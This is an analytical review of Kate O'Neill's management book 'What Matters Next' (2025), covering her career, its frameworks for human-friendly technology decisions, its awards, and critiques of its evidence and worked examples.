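# Kate O'Neill's "What Matters Next" (2025): a guide to human-friendly technology decisions

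## The book, its author and its reception

*What Matters Next* (2025), by the American consultant and speaker Kate O'Neill, is a management book about how company leaders should choose and adopt new technology, especially artificial intelligence, when it changes faster than they can plan. In the subtitle, O'Neill presents it as a leader's guide to "human-friendly tech decisions". Its concepts include the now-next continuum, which treats the present and future as a single line, and the insights-foresights model, which is a way to turn questions into educated guesses about what is coming. Another is "ethical acceleration", which means keeping pace with technology without giving up human values. Wiley published the 272-page hardcover in late January 2025. Ascent Audio released the audiobook (O'Neill and McNamara, 2025) in May, with a running time of a little over eight and a half hours.

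### O'Neill's career and earlier books

O'Neill studied languages before she worked in technology. In Inspired Purpose Partners' *Human-Centric Tech Leadership With Kate O'Neill*, a podcast interview from shortly before the book's publication, she recalled majoring in German with a minor in Russian linguistics, doing graduate work on how people acquire a second language, and planning for a time to become an interpreter at the United Nations. SpeakerHub's *Kate O'Neill*, a profile for conference organisers, lists her degree as a BA in German from the University of Illinois at Chicago. In 1994 she was working in the university's language laboratory when an acquaintance in the computer department showed her a graphical web browser. She built the laboratory a website, one of the university's first, and planned it around what students would want to know before they came in, such as how to check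 out computer resources. People still compiled lists of new websites by hand, and one of them included hers. Toshiba eventually recruited her to San Jose to write technical documents and build an intranet for its hardware developers.

She later became one of the first hundred employees at Netflix, where, according to SpeakerHub, she created the company's first content management role. She went on to found Meta Marketer, an analytics and digital strategy agency. Her present firm, KO Insights, advises organisations on how people experience automated and AI-led services, and Wiley names Google, IBM, McDonald's, Yale and the United Nations among her clients. Nearly all of this history comes from O'Neill herself or from profiles promoting her as a speaker, and these are the only sources for the several "firsts" in it.

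O'Neill's career matters to the book because she writes as a practitioner. In the same interview, she described giving talks as a way to "stress test" her ideas. Audience members come up afterwards and tell her which points match their own companies and which do not. These conversations are a good source of examples but a weaker test, since the people who stay to talk to a keynote speaker are not a representative sample of managers.

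O'Neill had written about the same theme before. *Pixels and Place* is about the links between people's experiences in physical and digital spaces. She summed up her position in the subtitle of *Tech Humanist* (2018), *How You Can Make Technology Better for Business and Better for Humans*. In *A Future So Bright* (2021), she argues for what she calls strategic optimism. She rejects the choice between dystopia and utopia as "an actively harmful dichotomy" and argues that the future will be whatever people do the work to make it. In her *What Matters Next Book Guide*, a companion for readers, O'Neill presents the new book as the last of a trilogy with *Tech Humanist* and *A Future So Bright*. The new book adds a procedure for making decisions.

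### "Tech humanist" and "human-friendly"

O'Neill uses "tech humanist" to mean someone who wants technology to serve both business goals and human well-being. In Electric Ladies Podcast's *What's a 'Tech Humanist'?* (2025), she described a relationship between business, people and technology in which technology comes last. A leader first asks where the company's objectives and good outcomes for people coincide, and only then uses technology to "amplify that alignment". The order matters because technology, she writes in the guide, has "an uncanny ability to take any input and scale it exponentially". On this view, a company that automates only to pursue its own objective will also scale up any harm that objective does to customers or staff.

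A "human-friendly" decision considers a technology's effects on people as well as on the business. In KO Insights' article *"What Matters Next" Selected for Thinkers50 2025 Best Management Books*, O'Neill defends the term against readers who take it to mean hostility to technology or a wish to slow progress. She argues that technology is not neutral, because each tool a company adopts changes how people work and deal with one another. She also writes that leaders need help in "slowing down long enough" to choose well, which is consistent with her defence if she means taking more time over decisions rather than slowing the technology itself.

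Job cuts show how the term applies in practice and where it stops being useful. O'Neill told Inspired Purpose Partners that some automation will inevitably make some roles unnecessary, and that a ban on all layoffs would be "silly". She asks managers to look for other places where the people affected could add value, and blames needless dismissals more on managers without vision than on the technology. She said the team at her own company constantly weighs new AI tools but never asks how a tool could get rid of someone. Her advice is workable if a firm has other work to offer. If it doesn't, a manager can use the definition to count the harm to staff, but not to decide how heavily to weigh that harm against the saving. The idea of an overlap between business goals and human needs has the same limit, since it is most useful to a leader when the two already agree.

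### Readers and chapter plan

O'Neill wrote *What Matters Next* primarily for business leaders. Her web page for the book also lists policymakers and anyone interested in the ethics of technology as intended readers, and describes the book as "not just for tech experts". The seven chapters fall into three parts, covering the leader's predicament, the methods, and leadership itself.

| Part | Chapter | First page |
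|---|---|---|
| I. A World That's Moving Too Fast | 1. The Conflicting Challenges of Leading in the Too-Fast World | 13 |
| | 2. Future Visioning: Transforming the Unknown into the Foreseeable | 39 |
| II. Making Human-Friendly Tech Decisions | 3. Future-Ready Decision-Making at Scale: The Insights-Foresights Model | 55 |
| | 4. Through-Line Thinking: Ethical Impacts and Beyond | 85 |
| | 5. Ethical Acceleration: Making Human-Friendly Tech Decisions Better and Faster | 131 |
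| | 6. Future-Ready Evolution | 163 |
| III. A Leader's Guide to the Future | 7. The Leadership That Matters Next | 191 |

The methods in Part II take up half the book. Chapter 4, on tracing how one decision affects other people and systems over time, is the longest at 46 pages. Chapter 7 is followed by a short conclusion and then an appendix that readers can use to draw up their own action plan.

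### The problem as O'Neill states it

*An Excerpt from What Matters Next*, an adapted version of the book's introduction published by the bookseller Porchlight, begins with speed and scale. O'Neill argues that companies now make decisions with data and algorithms across a global network, so mistakes spread widely and can do lasting harm. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, then raised the stakes by letting almost anyone reproduce skills and products that had seemed safe. Leaders often tell O'Neill that decisions are getting harder, and she thinks this is because they must balance what matters now against what is likely to matter later.

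O'Neill describes three competing demands on each decision, labelled "future, tech, and human". Leaders want the option that advances the company furthest and stays most open to change. They also have to bet on a technology that will succeed. And their choice will affect people over time, for instance by setting a precedent that weakens privacy or invites misuse by criminals or overzealous police. O'Neill compares the three demands to the old saying that a customer can pick only two of price, quality and schedule.

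A shop chain might want a face-recognition system to prevent theft. The most capable system may be the safest technical choice and the easiest to extend to new uses later, but customers have reason to fear those new uses, so the three demands conflict. O'Neill claims only that they "often misalign", which is weaker than the saying she borrows, and many decisions will avoid the dilemma. For example, a company that stores less customer data may both protect privacy and keep its options open.

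Bias makes matters worse because, O'Neill writes, people use the information they gather to support the option they already favor, though they like to think they weigh options rationally. She traces this to evolution. An ancestor who avoided an unfamiliar red berry because a similar one had caused sickness was more likely to survive, and the same instinct now inclines managers to play safe and miss opportunities. This accounts for only half of the problem the book addresses, because O'Neill worries at least as much about companies that move too fast, which a preference for safety cannot explain. Her guide does list biases that lead to either extreme as a topic for discussion.

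O'Neill illustrates the problem with a story from a technology conference. After her keynote, a senior operations executive gestured at the exhibitors' stands, with their slogans about AI, blockchain and quantum computing, and asked, "what does any of this mean?" The executive understood the vocabulary but wanted to know what it meant for her teams and the people they served. O'Neill's answer is to take "the next most meaningful step", however small, towards the future one expects.

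### The computing figures

To show that the acceleration is real, O'Neill cites computing power. She first gives Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a microchip doubles about every two years. Then she writes that computing power grew by 12 orders of magnitude between 1965 and 2015, "a doubling approximately every 1.3 years". A reader could easily take the second statement for a consequence of the first, and it is not. If a quantity doubles every *T* years, it multiplies over fifty years by 2 to the power 50/*T*:

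| Doubling time | Doublings, 1965–2015 | Growth over the 50 years | Growth over a 5-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Moore's law) | 25 | about 34 million times (7.5 orders of magnitude) | 5.7 times |
| 1.3 years (O'Neill's rounding) | 38.5 | about 380 billion times (11.6 orders) | 14 times |
| 1.25 years | 40 | about a trillion times (12 orders) | 16 times |

Growth of twelve orders of magnitude requires a doubling about every 1.25 years, so O'Neill's 1.3 is a slightly loose rounding. The gap between her two figures is far larger, a factor of roughly 30,000. Both could be true because they measure different things. Moore's law is about the number of transistors on one chip. "Computing power" usually means how many calculations a machine performs per second, which also depends on how fast the chip runs and how many chips work together. O'Neill hides this distinction by treating a doubling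 of transistors as a doubling of computing power. In the adapted introduction, she doesn't give a source for the twelve orders of magnitude or say which machines they compare.

O'Neill's argument holds with either figure, because it only needs exponential growth fast enough to make a plan out of date within a few rounds of change. A sixfold increase over a five-year plan would do that about as well as a sixteenfold one. The argument's weakness is that, with a constant doubling time, a manager in 1975 faced the same proportional change as a manager in 2015, so the figures cannot explain why decisions should be harder now. They also stop ten years before the book appeared. Her case that decisions have become harder therefore rests on what she says about global scale and generative AI, and on the testimony of the leaders she meets.

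### Awards, endorsements and reviews

The book's most prominent honour came from Thinkers50, a London organisation that ranks management thinkers and gives them awards. On 16 June 2025, Thinkers50 (2025) named it one of the year's ten best new management books, in an unranked list. Thinkers50 asked nominators to look for relevance to a current problem, rigour ("well researched and based on real-world examples") and readability. Books had to date from after January 2024, and nominators could not put forward their own. According to *The Profiteers by Christopher Marquis named to Thinkers50 top 10 booklist* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2025), the choice drew on nominations and opinions from the organisation's community of business thinkers and managers. The announcement does not give the number of nominations or describe how anyone checked a book's rigour. On the KO Insights site, O'Neill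 took the selection as a sign that her ideas had resonated with leaders who face technology decisions daily. The selection is fair evidence of that, but it does not show whether the book's methods work.

Thinkers50 has other ties to the book. Its founders, Stuart Crainer and Des Dearlove, endorsed it, and Wiley printed their praise on the back of the jacket. Wiley-VCH, the publisher's German company, lists the book in a "Thinkers 50 Series" but does not explain the label. Thinkers50 describes an imprint that it offers with Wiley and with Amplify Publishing Group. The titles it presents there include Hamilton Mann's *Artificial Integrity*, a Wiley book from the same top ten. O'Neill's book is probably part of this arrangement, though neither company says so explicitly. Six of the ten books on the list came from other publishers, and there is no evidence that the partnership influenced the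 selection. Still, the book's place on the list and the founders' endorsement should not count as two independent opinions.

Later in 2025, Thinkers50 put O'Neill on the eight-entry shortlist for its Digital Thinking Award, which went to Mann, according to Thinkers50's *Distinguished achievement awards*. She also entered the organisation's biennial ranking, below the ten numbered places. Thinkers50 bases that ranking partly on the quality of a thinker's ideas and partly on visibility, including media coverage and public speaking.

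Two further honours came from outside this circle. Porchlight, a company that sells business books in bulk, itself selected the book for its list of the 40 best of 2025, in the Leadership & Management category. The trade newsletter Shelf Awareness, in *Awards* (2025), quoted Porchlight's managing director, Sally Haldorson, who found in all 40 books a belief that people actively influence the future, which is close to O'Neill's own thesis. Dan Heath's *Reset* won the category in January 2026, as Shelf Awareness reported in *Awards* (2026). O'Neill's book was also a finalist in the technology section for business books at the International Book Awards. American Book Fest runs these awards and takes entries from authors, agents and publishers, so the finalists come only from the books entered.

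O'Neill's guide carries eight endorsements from authors, consultants and strategists, including April Rinne, Dan Pontefract and the two founders of Thinkers50. Publishers gather such praise to help sell a book, so it is best read as marketing. None of the endorsements describes a decision that someone made with O'Neill's methods.

Searches for independent reviews of *What Matters Next* in newspapers, trade review journals and academic journals found none. O'Neill's own media page, KO Insights' *Press*, lists nine podcast interviews between November 2024 and December 2025, four of them within nine days of the release, but no review of the book. The interviews are useful for O'Neill's explanations of her ideas, but interviewers seldom test the claims in a new book when they have invited its author to discuss it.

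On 29 December 2025, O'Neill's book had only seven reader ratings on Goodreads: five of five stars, one of four and one of three. The average was about 4.6, but with so few ratings, one more low score could have changed it noticeably. The only written review, posted in August 2025 by Tim Hughes, who is also an author, is entirely positive. Hughes praises the practical frameworks and the hopeful tone but does not mention having tried the frameworks.

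## Linking present decisions to an uncertain future

Leaders often believe they must choose between urgent work and investment in the future. O'Neill wants to free them from that choice with the now-next continuum, a single line from present to future. In the book's introduction, she compares a step along the line to planting a seed that becomes a tree if someone looks after it. *The Now-Next Continuum*, an article introducing the book's tools, describes three uses for the continuum.

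### Three uses and five questions

A leader can use the continuum to learn from past decisions. O'Neill advises a company to review its last three similar decisions before making a large investment in technology, and to ask which gave it something to build on and which left "technical debt", the extra work a quick fix creates later. The company may discover a habit, such as always buying from the same supplier. Three decisions are too few to tell a habit from bad luck, so the company should ask about the pattern next time rather than turn it into a rule.

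The continuum also helps a company manage a transition. In O'Neill's example, a firm moves its reports from spreadsheets to an AI analytics system and uses the changeover to see which manual work is still useful. It may find that its analysts' feel for the data becomes more valuable once software does the routine work. It can then redesign their jobs gradually instead of replacing them all at once.

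Finally, a leader can decide where to put effort by comparing the probable future, which will arrive if current trends continue, with the preferred one. O'Neill imagines a mid-sized manufacturer that is under pressure to automate but wants to keep its skilled workers. At each stage of automation, it moves some of them from production to quality control, maintenance or process improvement, where their knowledge is still useful. She thinks this could raise productivity and keep most employees. Whether it would work depends on the number of jobs involved, which her scenario doesn't give. If a hundred people leave the production line and the new jobs need only thirty, comparing the two futures doesn't tell the company what to do about the other seventy.

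For any large decision, O'Neill asks five questions:

1. What is the starting point, including the systems, relationships and skills the company can build on?
2. What future does the company want, and what would success mean for the people involved?
3. Where will current trends lead if it changes nothing?
4. Which steps connect the present with that future?
5. How will the company know along the way that it is on track?

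The fourth question most distinguishes this from ordinary planning, because O'Neill wants every step to be useful on its own. In another of her scenarios, a software company builds a new data system beside its old one and moves customers across gradually. If the money runs out halfway, the customers who have moved still have a better service, but the company must run both systems for a while. O'Neill also warns that some leaders will use the continuum as an excuse to keep analysing, and she tells them to set deadlines for decisions.

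### Transformation, innovation and the Netflix boxes

O'Neill distinguishes transformation from innovation. Transformation means catching up with changes that have already happened, such as new customer expectations or a competitor's better service. Innovation means acting ahead of such changes, often on problems that customers have not yet noticed. In an August 2025 interview, SuperCreativity Podcast's *AI Decision-Making & The Future of Leadership*, she said that chief executives from outside technology tend to confuse the two. For example, many retailers and fast-food companies rushed to add mobile ordering during the Covid pandemic, which she counts as transformation because Starbucks and Dunkin' Donuts already had it.

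O'Neill's main example of innovation comes from her time at Netflix. She recalled that between 1999 and 2001 the company was a tiny DVD-rental business compared with Blockbuster, the dominant chain of video shops. Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, and his team still funded research on set-top boxes, a forerunner of streaming, so that the company would be ready for new technology if it ever overtook Blockbuster.

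Neil Hunt, who joined Netflix in 1999 and became its chief product officer, gave a more complicated account in Internet History Podcast's *Neil Hunt on Netflix and the Story of Netflix Streaming* (2017). He agreed that Netflix had always meant to deliver video over the internet, but he dated the first box prototypes to 2003 or 2004. Internet connections were too slow to stream a film, so the box would download it overnight. Netflix cancelled these projects at the height of its competition with Blockbuster. It began serious work on streaming in about 2006 and launched it in 2007, without the download box. TechSpot's *How Netflix Made It* emphasizes YouTube more, which appeared in 2005 and showed Netflix what streaming could do. O'Neill and Hunt were both speaking from memory, and some research may have come before the prototypes.

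Hunt's version supports part of O'Neill's lesson. Netflix was right that films would be delivered over the internet but wrong about the product, so its general preparation was worth more than its specific guess. But the cancellation counts against O'Neill's claim that choosing between present and future is a "false dichotomy", because under enough pressure Netflix did choose the present. Hunt thinks it beat Blockbuster by concentrating on its existing service. Netflix is also a famous success, and companies that paid for speculative research and then failed seldom appear in management books, so this one case cannot show how often such spending pays off.

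Many projects involve both transformation and innovation, and O'Neill separates the two. In her data-platform scenario, the new system is transformation, and any predictive tools the company later builds on it could be innovation. She recommends making the platform stable before pursuing new ideas. Netflix did not follow this order, since it worked on internet delivery well before its DVD business was safe.

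The distinction holds if a manager applies it to tasks rather than to whole projects. Suppose a bank builds a mobile app because its rivals have one, and adds a feature that no rival offers. The bank can give the ordinary app a fixed budget and compare it with existing apps, but it needs to test the new feature in a small trial and accept that the feature may fail. The distinction helps much less when one piece of software does both jobs and the bank cannot separate the costs. The manager would then do better to ask whether customers already want the product and whether competitors already sell it, which are among the checks O'Neill suggests for drawing the distinction.

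### From questions to bankable foresights

O'Neill's insights-foresights model is a four-step method for working out what is likely to matter, which the continuum does not explain how to do. The method begins with a question. In *The Questions-Insights-Foresights Model*, KO Insights calls a question a renewable resource because a company can ask it again after the old answer has expired. The company then collects partial answers, even conflicting ones. O'Neill told the SuperCreativity Podcast that colleagues give different answers because, like the people around the proverbial elephant, each sees only one side.

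The third step is to find an insight, a short and lasting truth that makes sense of the partial answers. KO Insights' *Why Insights* describes anything that now needs transformation as "a place where an answer used to be correct". The insight behind the old answer probably still holds, even if it is no longer enough. In the last step, the company considers its insights alongside outside trends to form a foresight, an educated guess about what may matter later. O'Neill calls this guess "bankable" because the company can save it until it is needed.

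The model's least clear step is the one from partial answers to an insight. KO Insights treats tension between answers as a sign of a hidden truth, which it sometimes is, but the model includes no rule for telling a revealing disagreement from a plain mistake. For example, if one manager says most callers want refunds and another says most want repairs, someone should count the calls instead of looking for a hidden truth.

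O'Neill's own example, which she described as "totally made up", is a company that is installing call-centre software. It has to choose a taxonomy, the set of categories it will use to organise its information. She doesn't name the two schemes it is considering, so suppose the company sells furniture. One scheme follows its design collections, and the other follows the customer's problem, such as a late delivery or a missing part. The four steps would then go like this:

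- **Question.** How should the company organise its call-centre information?
- **Partial answers.** The brand team says that customers know the furniture by collection. The call-centre staff say that callers begin with what went wrong.
- **Insight.** The company values design and a branded experience above all. This is O'Neill's own insight for the example, and it settles the decision in favour of the collections.
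- **Bankable foresight.** If people find the other scheme more natural, the company will have to deal with that at some point. O'Neill suggests a partnership or a referral arrangement. The furniture company might, for instance, send delivery questions straight to its carrier.

For now, the company only records the foresight. KO Insights' later article *Future-Readiness vs. Predictions* recommends keeping lists of signals, insights and foresights and updating them regularly. A list is of little use unless something prompts the company to act on it, and O'Neill gives no such prompt for the call centre. The furniture company could set one itself by deciding to reopen the question if staff have to transfer more than, say, one call in five.

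The example also has a weakness that matters in a book about human-friendly decisions. Its insight is about what the company values, and it leaves the callers' habits as a problem for later. A week's trial of both schemes with real callers would have cost little and might have changed the decision.

Netflix's early investment in what became streaming is only a loose example of a bankable foresight, though the show notes for AI-Curious' *How to Make Human-First Tech Decisions, w/ Tech Humanist Kate O'Neill*, another podcast interview, list it under that heading. A bankable foresight needs no immediate action, but Netflix spent money. The example works if "banking" a foresight can include a small investment. That definition would be more useful, because a company that has only written down a guess may react too slowly when the guess comes true.

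### "Future-ready" instead of "future-proof"

O'Neill's clients often ask her whether a project is "future-proof". In *Future-Ready, not "Future-proof"*, a passage from the book, she calls the word "a bit silly" because nothing can keep the future from arriving, whereas child-proofing a living room does keep children from hurting themselves. She also thinks the word makes leaders defensive. She prefers "future-ready", which means able to adapt as things change, and compares the preparation to an athlete's training. For instance, a technology company does not need to be first to spot the next big social media trend if it is willing and able to change its marketing when the trend arrives.

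The objection to "future-proof" is partly about wording, since people who use the term usually mean only that something will not go out of date soon. In practice, a company that wants a future-proof system looks for the product that will last longest, while one that wants to be future-ready might accept a less impressive product if it can easily move its data out later.

O'Neill is less consistent about prediction. In the book, she calls the future "at least somewhat knowable and predictable", because past and present decisions shape it. KO Insights later called making predictions "the opposite of future-readiness", arguing that people who commit to one outcome stop noticing evidence against it. In the same article, KO Insights asks leaders to identify the most likely scenario and concedes that this involves prediction. Its real objection is to a single confident forecast. A manager who writes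 down a 60 per cent chance of an outcome and revises it every quarter is also predicting, but can change course and later check how accurate the estimates were.

### Short-sightedness and "extreme longtermism"

O'Neill's guide to the book touches on how far ahead a leader should look. It lists "both shortsightedness and extreme longtermism" as flawed approaches, but only as a topic for discussion, and it doesn't define either term or explain why the approaches are flawed.

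A company that looks only at the current quarter misses problems that arise later, often for other people. The Institute for the Future (2024), a forecasting organisation, gives the example of cheap internet-connected devices such as thermostats, which stay in homes for many years and become a security risk for everyone once nobody supports them.

In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism roughly as the moral view that making the far future go better is one of today's key priorities. They contrast it with ordinary calls for long-term thinking, which cover decades or perhaps a century. For a longtermist, the right thing to do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. The philosopher William MacAskill bases the view on three claims: future people count, there could be many of them, and people today can make their lives better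 (*What We Owe the Future*, quoted in PopMatters' *Could Longtermism Cause Short-Term Damage?*).

*Longtermism and its Limits* also describes a stronger version, strong longtermism, which gives future people the same moral weight as the living. Because future people vastly outnumber the living, on this view their interests always take priority. Crary (2023), a critic of longtermism, points to the same distinction between the weaker and stronger versions with the phrase "a moral priority, if not the moral priority".

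O'Neill's guide asks leaders to move towards the future "without abandoning present responsibilities". Read as an objection to longtermism, this applies to the strong version, which can favour the future over the present in every case. Even so, strong longtermists have a practical reason to keep living people healthy and educated, since those people have to do the work of improving the future. The objection applies much less to the moderate version, which treats the long-term future as one key priority among others. In Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022), MacAskill denied that longtermism means sacrificing the needs of the present, and cited pandemic prevention as something that helps people both now and later. O'Neill could accept that example without changing her position.

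An objection about foresight would also apply to moderate longtermism. O'Neill mentions futurist organisations whose projections span thousands of years, but tells leaders that their own foresight "most likely doesn't need to stretch that far", since distant decisions are harder to see clearly. If nobody can tell how an action will turn out over such a period, even a moderate longtermist has no basis for choosing it. Greaves and colleagues treat this as an open question and discuss it in part of their book. O'Neill, however, is advising managers about their own decisions, not arguing about what people owe to distant generations. Other critics do attack the moderate view directly. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review on Rupert Read's website, classes MacAskill's book as moderate and still finds its conclusions "deeply problematic". But it objects to the idea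 that bigger is better, which O'Neill doesn't discuss. Her objection therefore applies only to the strongest version of longtermism, as the word "extreme" suggests.

### Evidence from corporate foresight

KO Insights supports the last step of the model with research on corporate foresight, the practices that companies use to notice and prepare for change. It claims that organisations with systematic foresight "consistently outperform those without" and cites *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018).

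Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 firms to a survey in autumn 2008. They wanted European multinationals with revenues above €100 million that already practised foresight. Of the 135 that replied, 52 gave incomplete or inconsistent answers, which left 83. Managers answered 35 questions about their firm's foresight practices and 10 about how complex and volatile its environment was. Rohrbeck and Kum used the answers to score the quality of each firm's foresight and its need for foresight, both on a four-level scale, then compared the two scores to sort the firms into four groups. Seven years later, they found profit figures for 70 of the firms and stock-market values for 42.

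| Group | Foresight compared with need | Share of firms, 2008 | Average profitability, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal | 36% | 16% |
| Neurotic | More than needed | 16% | about 10% |
| Vulnerable | One level too low | 48%, together with "in danger" | about 10% |
| In danger | Two or more levels too low | | about 9% |

Average profitability across all the firms was 12 per cent. Vigilant firms made up 63 per cent of those in the top fifth of their industry for profitability, but only 24 per cent of those in the bottom fifth. The vigilant firms' stock-market value grew by 75 per cent on average over the seven years, compared with 25 per cent for all the listed firms.

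These differences are large, but the groups are small. Forty per cent of the vigilant firms had moved up within their industry and 5 per cent had moved down. That 5 per cent was a single firm, so the group had only about twenty firms. Rohrbeck and Kum ran no formal significance test and instead counted any difference above 15 per cent as significant. They recommend that later studies use larger samples and control for past performance and research spending.

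The study's timing is another problem, because the first survey took place during a financial crisis. In 2008, the most profitable firms were less well prepared than the least profitable ones. Rohrbeck and Kum take this as a sign that foresight takes years to raise profits and that good preparation was not simply a by-product of success. But firms that start with low profits have more room to rise, and firms tend to recover from an unusually bad year whatever they do. Recovery could explain some of the improvement, but it explains less well why so many vigilant firms ended up at the top rather than back at the average.

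The study also doesn't support KO Insights' claim as worded. It compared firms by how well their foresight matched their needs, not by whether they had foresight. Neurotic firms had more foresight than they needed, and the average market value of the listed ones fell by 6 per cent, the worst result of any group. In a summary from EDHEC, a French business school, Rohrbeck suggests that companies too focused on the future lose touch with the present. The result for neurotic firms fits the now-next continuum better than the finding KO Insights cites.

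Rohrbeck and Kum tested foresight in general, and they collected their data years before O'Neill's book appeared. They asked, for example, how widely a firm scans for change, how well its foresight staff are connected and whether it rewards people for spotting signals. One item, on whether people often challenge basic assumptions, comes close to O'Neill's first step. No item measures whether managers turn conflicting answers into insights or store foresights for later. Rohrbeck and Kum also count prototypes and other experiments as part of foresight, which would include the boxes that Netflix built and abandoned, but O'Neill's four steps contain no such stage.

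Research on joint planning is a little more relevant to the step of gathering partial answers. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports that when organisations facing the uncertainty of Brexit planned scenarios together, participants noticed things they would have missed separately. That supports asking people with different viewpoints, which many planning methods do.

### Can anyone test the model?

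James Taylor, host of the SuperCreativity Podcast, put the problem to O'Neill. He had been reading about early twentieth-century Vienna, where people would ask whether an idea was testable and repeatable. An idea that failed might be nice, he said, but it was "not real". He assumed O'Neill tested her models by trying them with different clients.

O'Neill replied that some things can be tested with numbers and others "in more of a qualitative way". Her example of a qualitative test was whether a leader sits up and suddenly sees a problem clearly. She recalled a guest lecture at Harvard where she took executives through the model and asked at every step for examples from their own organisations, and someone always had one.

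Qualitative tests can be good, but this one measures whether executives understand the model and find it appealing. They might feel just as clear about a method that led them to worse decisions. The Harvard executives were also applying the model to situations they already knew, which is much easier than using it to anticipate events. A harder test would use the foresight lists that KO Insights recommends. Two groups of managers could list what they expect to matter, one using the four steps and the other holding an ordinary planning meeting. Two years later, someone who didn't know which group wrote which list could score both.

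Taylor suggested trying out decisions on a simulated copy of a business. O'Neill had built data models of companies at her earlier agency, sometimes with invented data, to see how a change in one place would affect results elsewhere. She found the parallel interesting but said she had not connected it to insights and foresights.

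## Weighing the harms of acting against the harms of waiting

A company that has worked out what may matter later still has to decide how fast to move. O'Neill asks it to compare the harms of action, which come from adopting a technology too quickly, with the harms of inaction, which come from waiting too long. To find harms that are easy to miss, the company traces how one decision affects other people and systems over time, a method called through-line thinking. This should lead to ethical acceleration, a pace O'Neill sums up as "Move fast, but don't break humanity."

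Managers should distinguish between two kinds of inaction, failing to adopt something useful and failing to stop something harmful. O'Neill is describing the second when she writes that the longer people put off dealing with a known harm, "the more we invoke the harms of inaction". Her point supports withdrawing a harmful technology quickly, but it doesn't support launching a new one quickly.

### Amazon Go and X

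The guide says the book includes companies that moved too fast and others that moved too slowly, but it doesn't name any. O'Neill's account of Amazon Go comes from interviews, and her account of the social network X from a later article.

Amazon Go is a grocery shop without checkouts. Customers scan an app at the gate, cameras and sensors record what they take, and the app charges them as they leave. In a January 2025 interview, What If? So What?'s *What If Tech Could Be More Human?*, O'Neill recalled that the app told new customers not to take anything off the shelf for anyone else, because they would have to pay for it. When she asks audiences who has done this for someone or had it done for them, practically everyone raises a hand. She suspects somebody at Amazon could not solve the billing problem and simply banned the behaviour. The ban deprives shoppers who can't reach the top shelf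 of help and lonely shoppers of a moment of contact. O'Neill fears that over generations the system could change how people help one another. She has also discussed the case with AI-Curious and in Black Podcasting's *Kate O’Neill on Navigating the Future of Technology Without Losing Our Humanity* (2026).

The example suits through-line thinking because the harm would not show up in the sales data. The customer still gets the groceries and leaves sooner. But the fear about later generations is speculation. The show of hands establishes only that helping is common. O'Neill also assumed that the system would become one of the dominant forms of retail, since a rule in a few shops would hardly change anyone's manners. Somebody could test whether Amazon Go reduces helping at all by counting how often customers help each other there and in an ordinary shop of the same size.

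Speed has little to do with this case, because opening a year later would have helped only if someone had noticed the problem and used the year to let customers hand items to each other.

KO Insights' *When Does Presence Become Permission?* describes a case where speed mattered more. In it, O'Neill explains why she deleted her X account. She says xAI had laid off its trust and safety team before people began using its Grok image generator to make sexualised pictures of women and children, with up to 6,000 requests an hour. The platform took nine days to respond properly. xAI therefore harmed the same people twice, by releasing the tool too early and by acting too late once it was being misused.

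O'Neill asked herself four questions when deciding whether to stay or leave: where the evidence suggested the technology was heading, what continued use supported, what the company would have to show before she came back, and what she owed the people who suffer most when safeguards fail. She advises leaders to write down their conditions for adopting a technology before a crisis, because pressure will make them less clear later.

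In the same article, she tells leaders to put governance before speed and to give someone the power to say "not yet". This is hard to reconcile with her advice to move fast. The summary of an interview, Experiencing Data's *Designing Tech with People in Mind* (2025), addresses the conflict by saying that human-centred methods are not slow, because they give companies structures that speed up good choices and prevent expensive mistakes. This is plausible for a company that makes many similar decisions and can reuse its criteria. Still, a person with the power to say "not yet" will sometimes use it and delay a launch.

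### A support desk with a two-day queue

A fictional firm receives 10,000 support requests a month, each from a different customer, and takes two days to answer. An AI assistant could answer 9,000 of them immediately but would give 100 of those customers harmful advice. The firm can launch the assistant now or spend three months making it safer. For simplicity, suppose the firm's staff never give harmful advice and the other 1,000 customers still wait two days.

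| Over three months | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered at once | 27,000 | 0 |
| Requests in the two-day queue | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Total days that customers spend waiting | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Customers who receive harmful advice | 300 | 0 |

Launching now saves customers 54,000 days of waiting and harms 300 of them. For each person harmed, 90 people avoid a two-day wait.

O'Neill's comparison requires a manager to consider both the 300 and the queue, even one who cares only about efficiency or only about safety. Through-line thinking would then improve the table's entries. Some people in the queue may suffer harm, for instance if their heating has failed in winter. Human staff also make mistakes. If they would have given bad advice to 40 of the same 9,000 customers, the assistant adds only 60 cases a month, or one for every 150 people who get a quick answer.

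The manager still has to decide how many quick answers justify one harmful one, and O'Neill does not give a ratio in the guide or the article on X. The queue is clearly worse than bad advice that wastes ten minutes of a customer's time on the phone, but many people would choose the queue if bad advice could lead someone to erase the only copies of their family photographs.

O'Neill says more about who bears the harm. In her article, she asks leaders to identify the people most at risk and check whether those people have a say in the decision. Here the firm might find that most of the 100 are customers writing in a second language. That would be a good reason to fix the assistant for them first, but the firm would still have to decide how much harm to accept in the meantime.

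Permanent harm is harder to address. O'Neill wants companies to be able to "reverse the ratchet", which means reviewing their past technology decisions and dropping tools that no longer meet their standards. Such a review could lead the firm to switch off its assistant, but it could not bring back the photographs. The firm needs a separate rule, such as never letting the assistant answer when a mistake could do permanent damage.

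A rule like that could also make the choice easier. Suppose that 8,000 of the 9,000 requests are routine and produce only 5 of the 100 harmful answers. The firm could launch the assistant for only those requests and help 1,600 people for each one harmed. Staff would keep handling the other 1,000, where the assistant would help only about ten people for each one it harmed. This resembles the gradual changeovers that O'Neill recommends under the now-next continuum, and is probably better than launching everything or nothing.

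### Is the wrong technology better than none?

Many leaders wait because they are afraid of choosing badly. On the SuperCreativity Podcast, O'Neill described a company that updates its customer service, and then an entirely new technology appears three to six months later. She said the company would usually still be "so much better off" than if it had done nothing, because a company that is already changing can switch tools more easily.

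O'Neill's claim has some merit, because a first project makes a company clean up its data and write down how its staff work, which helps with the second. But switching systems also has costs, such as cancellation fees, moving the data again and retraining staff who have only just been trained. The claim is true only if the savings from the wrong system, plus the value of the experience, exceed what the company spent on installing and leaving it. Suppose the wrong system cost $80,000 to install and $20,000 to leave, saved $30,000 while it ran, and gave the staff experience that made the next system $20,000 cheaper. The company is then $50,000 behind a rival that waited and bought the right system.

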